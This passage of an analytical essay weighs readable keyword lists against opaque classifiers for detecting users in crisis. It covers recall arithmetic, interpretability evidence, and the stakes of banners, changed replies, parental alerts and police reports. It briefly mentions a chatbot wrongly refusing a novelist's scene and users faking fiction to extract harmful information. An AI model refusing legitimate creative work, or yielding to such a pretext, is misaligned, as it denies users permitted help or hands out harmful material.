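The comparison with drugs also has limits. Cinà and colleagues point out that medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because hospitals want to control how the machines can fail. A drug's molecule also stays the same after a trial, whereas a company can update a classifier overnight and users' slang can change within months.

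Cinà and colleagues argue that medicine needs both explanations and trials, and that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting an expensive trial.

London's argument also requires that somebody has tested the detector. It supports using a classifier that a service has checked on its own traffic. It gives little support to the classifiers in ChatGPT and Claude, whose owners publish neither recall nor false-alarm rates, or to a phrase list that nobody has tested.

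Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard instead reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors act on its output. Suppose a phrase list has 85% recall, a classifier has 92%, and counsellors act on every correct flag from the list. If they distrust the classifier and ignore more than about 8% of its correct flags, the list will help more people. This matters for a crisis line with human staff, but a helpline banner appears whether or not anybody trusts the classifier.

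### Seventy more misses

With the same recall figures, the list misses 150 of every 1,000 crises and the classifier misses 80, so choosing the list means 70 more misses. The list is preferable only if its readability prevents at least that much harm by helping people find errors that testing would not reveal. The gap can be much larger in practice, as at the Israeli hotline, where the difference in recall amounted to about 230 misses per 1,000 crises.

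The list would match the classifier if its owner found phrases that recovered 70 of its 150 misses, or 47%. But an owner who learned of those phrases from reports of missed crises, as Cerebral did, could use the same reports to retrain a classifier. Being readable gives the list an advantage only when people find errors by reading it that they would not have found by testing.

A hidden fault in the classifier could also cancel its advantage. Suppose an update cuts its recall in half, to 46%. In about eight weeks, the fault would cause as many additional missed crises as the list's lower recall causes in a year. A service that ran 100 known crisis messages through the classifier every morning would almost certainly notice the fault on the first day.

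Faults that affect one group are more worrying. If a classifier missed every crisis in a dialect that accounts for a tenth of all crises, it would lose about 92 detections per 1,000 crises. Daily tests that didn't include the dialect would never reveal the gap, and reading a phrase list may not reveal it either.

### Whether reading exposes hidden errors

Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. This shortcut could easily have improved the network's scores on tests with similar images, and Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed it.

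Low and colleagues' model of imminent danger may have learned a similar shortcut by relying on signs that counsellors were already discussing whether to send help. If so, the shortcut would have looked like skill in a test on more conversations from the same service.

Other evidence suggests that people often overlook errors in models they can read. Ghassemi cited an experiment in a talk in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they had no explanation. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of medical software, also cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. These results may not apply to auditors, who may be more alert than people who use a model's predictions because their job is to find faults.

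Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, are more optimistic about explanations, even those that only approximate a model. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when software highlighted parts of the X-ray, and were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. They also acknowledge experiments in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse.

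An experiment could measure how much reading a crisis detector's rules or weights helps auditors find faults. Researchers would plant the same kinds of fault, such as a missing slang term or an identity word that triggers false alarms, in a phrase list, a weighted word model and a classifier. One group of auditors would read the list or the weights and run tests, while another would only run tests. The benefit of reading would be the number of extra faults the first group found in the same number of hours. To estimate how many misses fixing those faults would prevent, the researchers would need to know how often each one affects real messages.

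The service would also need each detector's recall and false-alarm rate on the same real messages, including a sample that neither flagged. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Under that rule, studies of black-box crisis detectors would report the keyword baseline that most recent studies omit.

Where staff review flags, the service should test whether seeing the detector's reasons improves their decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends judging explanations by their effect on people's decisions, speed or reliance on the model, and notes that earlier work found no reliable improvement.

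### Four uses of a flag

The choice of detector also depends on what happens after a flag. A keyword list that misses 70 more crises than a classifier can make up for them by raising fewer false alarms. The table shows how many fewer it would need at a base rate of 0.5%, or 1,000 crises among 199,000 harmless messages. The relative weights of misses and false alarms are invented, and using one base rate for all four actions is a simplification.

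| Action | False alarms as bad as one miss | Act when the probability exceeds | Fewer false alarms needed | As a share of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 | 0.5% | 14,000 | 7.0% |
| Changed reply | 50 | 2% | 3,500 | 1.8% |
| Alert to a parent or school | 5 | 17% | 350 | 0.18% |
| Report to police | 1 | 50% | 70 | 0.04% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages would raise 3,980 false alarms in this traffic. For the banner, the keyword list's extra misses would outweigh the benefit of eliminating all of these false alarms. For the alert to a parent, lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 1.8% would be enough to make up for the extra misses.

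The more harm false alarms do, the more precision matters relative to recall. That doesn't necessarily favour the readable detector. A plain phrase list flags jokes and denials that a good classifier ignores, so it can have both lower recall and more false alarms.

The helpline banner is the clearest case for preferring the more accurate detector. The user can dismiss a mistaken banner, nobody else learns about it, and there is no decision to contest.

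A false alarm does more harm when it changes the chatbot's reply. The chatbot may refuse to help a novelist with a scene, or give someone asking about a friend advice meant for a suicidal person. No human reviews the flag before the chatbot answers, but the user can object in the next message. A detector that reads the whole conversation can take the objection into account, whereas a phrase list will flag the same words again. The more accurate detector is usually the better choice here too, though it must still detect people who pretend to be writing a novel to get harmful information.

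The public has the best reason to demand a readable detector when it sends alerts to parents and schools. A false alarm can reveal a pupil's private life to people with power over them, and the pupil has little chance to object beforehand. If the school publishes its phrase list, parents and pupils can challenge an entry such as "gay" before it harms anyone. A school that uses a classifier could publish the categories it detects, its false-alarm rates for different groups and the rules for contacting a parent.

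Knowing why a detector raised a flag may not help the person it concerns. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, describe an invented patient who shares a news story with the comment "brb, jumping off the balcony now". An app alerts the patient's psychiatrist, who applies for a mandatory evaluation even though the patient says they aren't suicidal. A phrase list would have given a clear reason for the flag, but the outcome could have been the same unless the psychiatrist took the patient's denial seriously.

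Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation people want from a right to explanation. A flagged pupil may benefit more from seeing the message, learning who has read it, explaining what it meant and having a mistaken record deleted. A school can offer all of this whichever detector it uses.

Explanations can also be counterproductive in crisis detection. Telling a suicidal teenager which phrase triggered an alert mainly teaches them to avoid the phrase, and leaves them in just as much danger. Explanations work better in lending, where a bank can tell someone that a smaller debt would have got them the loan, and paying off debt makes them a safer borrower. Rudin uses similar reasoning to argue that a well-designed system can be open without people gaming it.

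Reports to police need the most human judgement. The person concerned usually can't contest the report before officers arrive, so reviewers should have to establish the danger from the conversation itself. OpenAI refers so few cases to the police that staff could write out their reasons every time. High recall is still useful in the detector, which finds conversations for those reviewers.

Human review makes a readable detector less important for messages than for many other kinds of data. A reviewer can check a flag by reading the message, whereas a judge can't tell from a COMPAS score what a defendant will do. In a conversation of 300 messages, the reviewer may need help finding the worrying part, so a classifier can score each message. The rules for when a flag leads to a phone call or a police visit can be fully readable even when the detector isn't.

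### A short public list as a guaranteed minimum

A service could publish a short list of explicit phrases that always raise a flag and use a classifier for everything else. Anyone could test the list by sending one of its phrases, and a model update couldn't stop those phrases from being flagged. The list would also catch obvious phrases that the classifier missed.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tests a similar idea on chatbots' replies instead of users' messages. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology wrote four safety checks covering crisis resources, referrals, medication advice and the risk of reinforcing harmful ideas. The paper points out that a company's own developers usually write such rules. Clinicians could also write the minimum list for users' messages, and people who have been through a crisis could suggest phrases.

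In the earlier example, the backup list found 20 more of the 500 crises but raised about 98 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra crisis. That is a very good ratio for a banner. For a parental alert, where the table above treats one miss as equal to five false alarms, the list would do almost no net good, and for a police report it would do more harm than good. The list might also find far fewer than 20 extra crises, because a classifier already catches many explicit phrases.

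The readable keyword list would also explain few of the decisions to people who ask why they were flagged. In the same example, the two detectors together flag about 2,560 messages, but only 300 of them (12%) contain a listed phrase, and the classifier alone flags the rest. The list matches a larger share of the real crises that the service catches, 200 of 470 (43%).

A published list could also give false reassurance. A company could advertise that it catches every listed phrase while its classifier misses most indirect messages, and a regulator might accept the demonstration because it is easy to check. The company should publish the recall of the whole system beside the list. Auditors should also check that the banner appears, because a later step could drop a flag even if the rule is guaranteed to raise it.

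For alerts that reach other people, a service could use its keyword list to test each classifier update before release, instead of using it to scan live messages. Staff would place every listed phrase in hundreds of sincere messages, jokes, quotations and denials, and reject the update if the classifier missed too many of the sincere messages or flagged too many of the others. The service could then no longer guarantee that a listed phrase triggers an alert, but "I'm not suicidal" would not set one off just because it contains a listed word.
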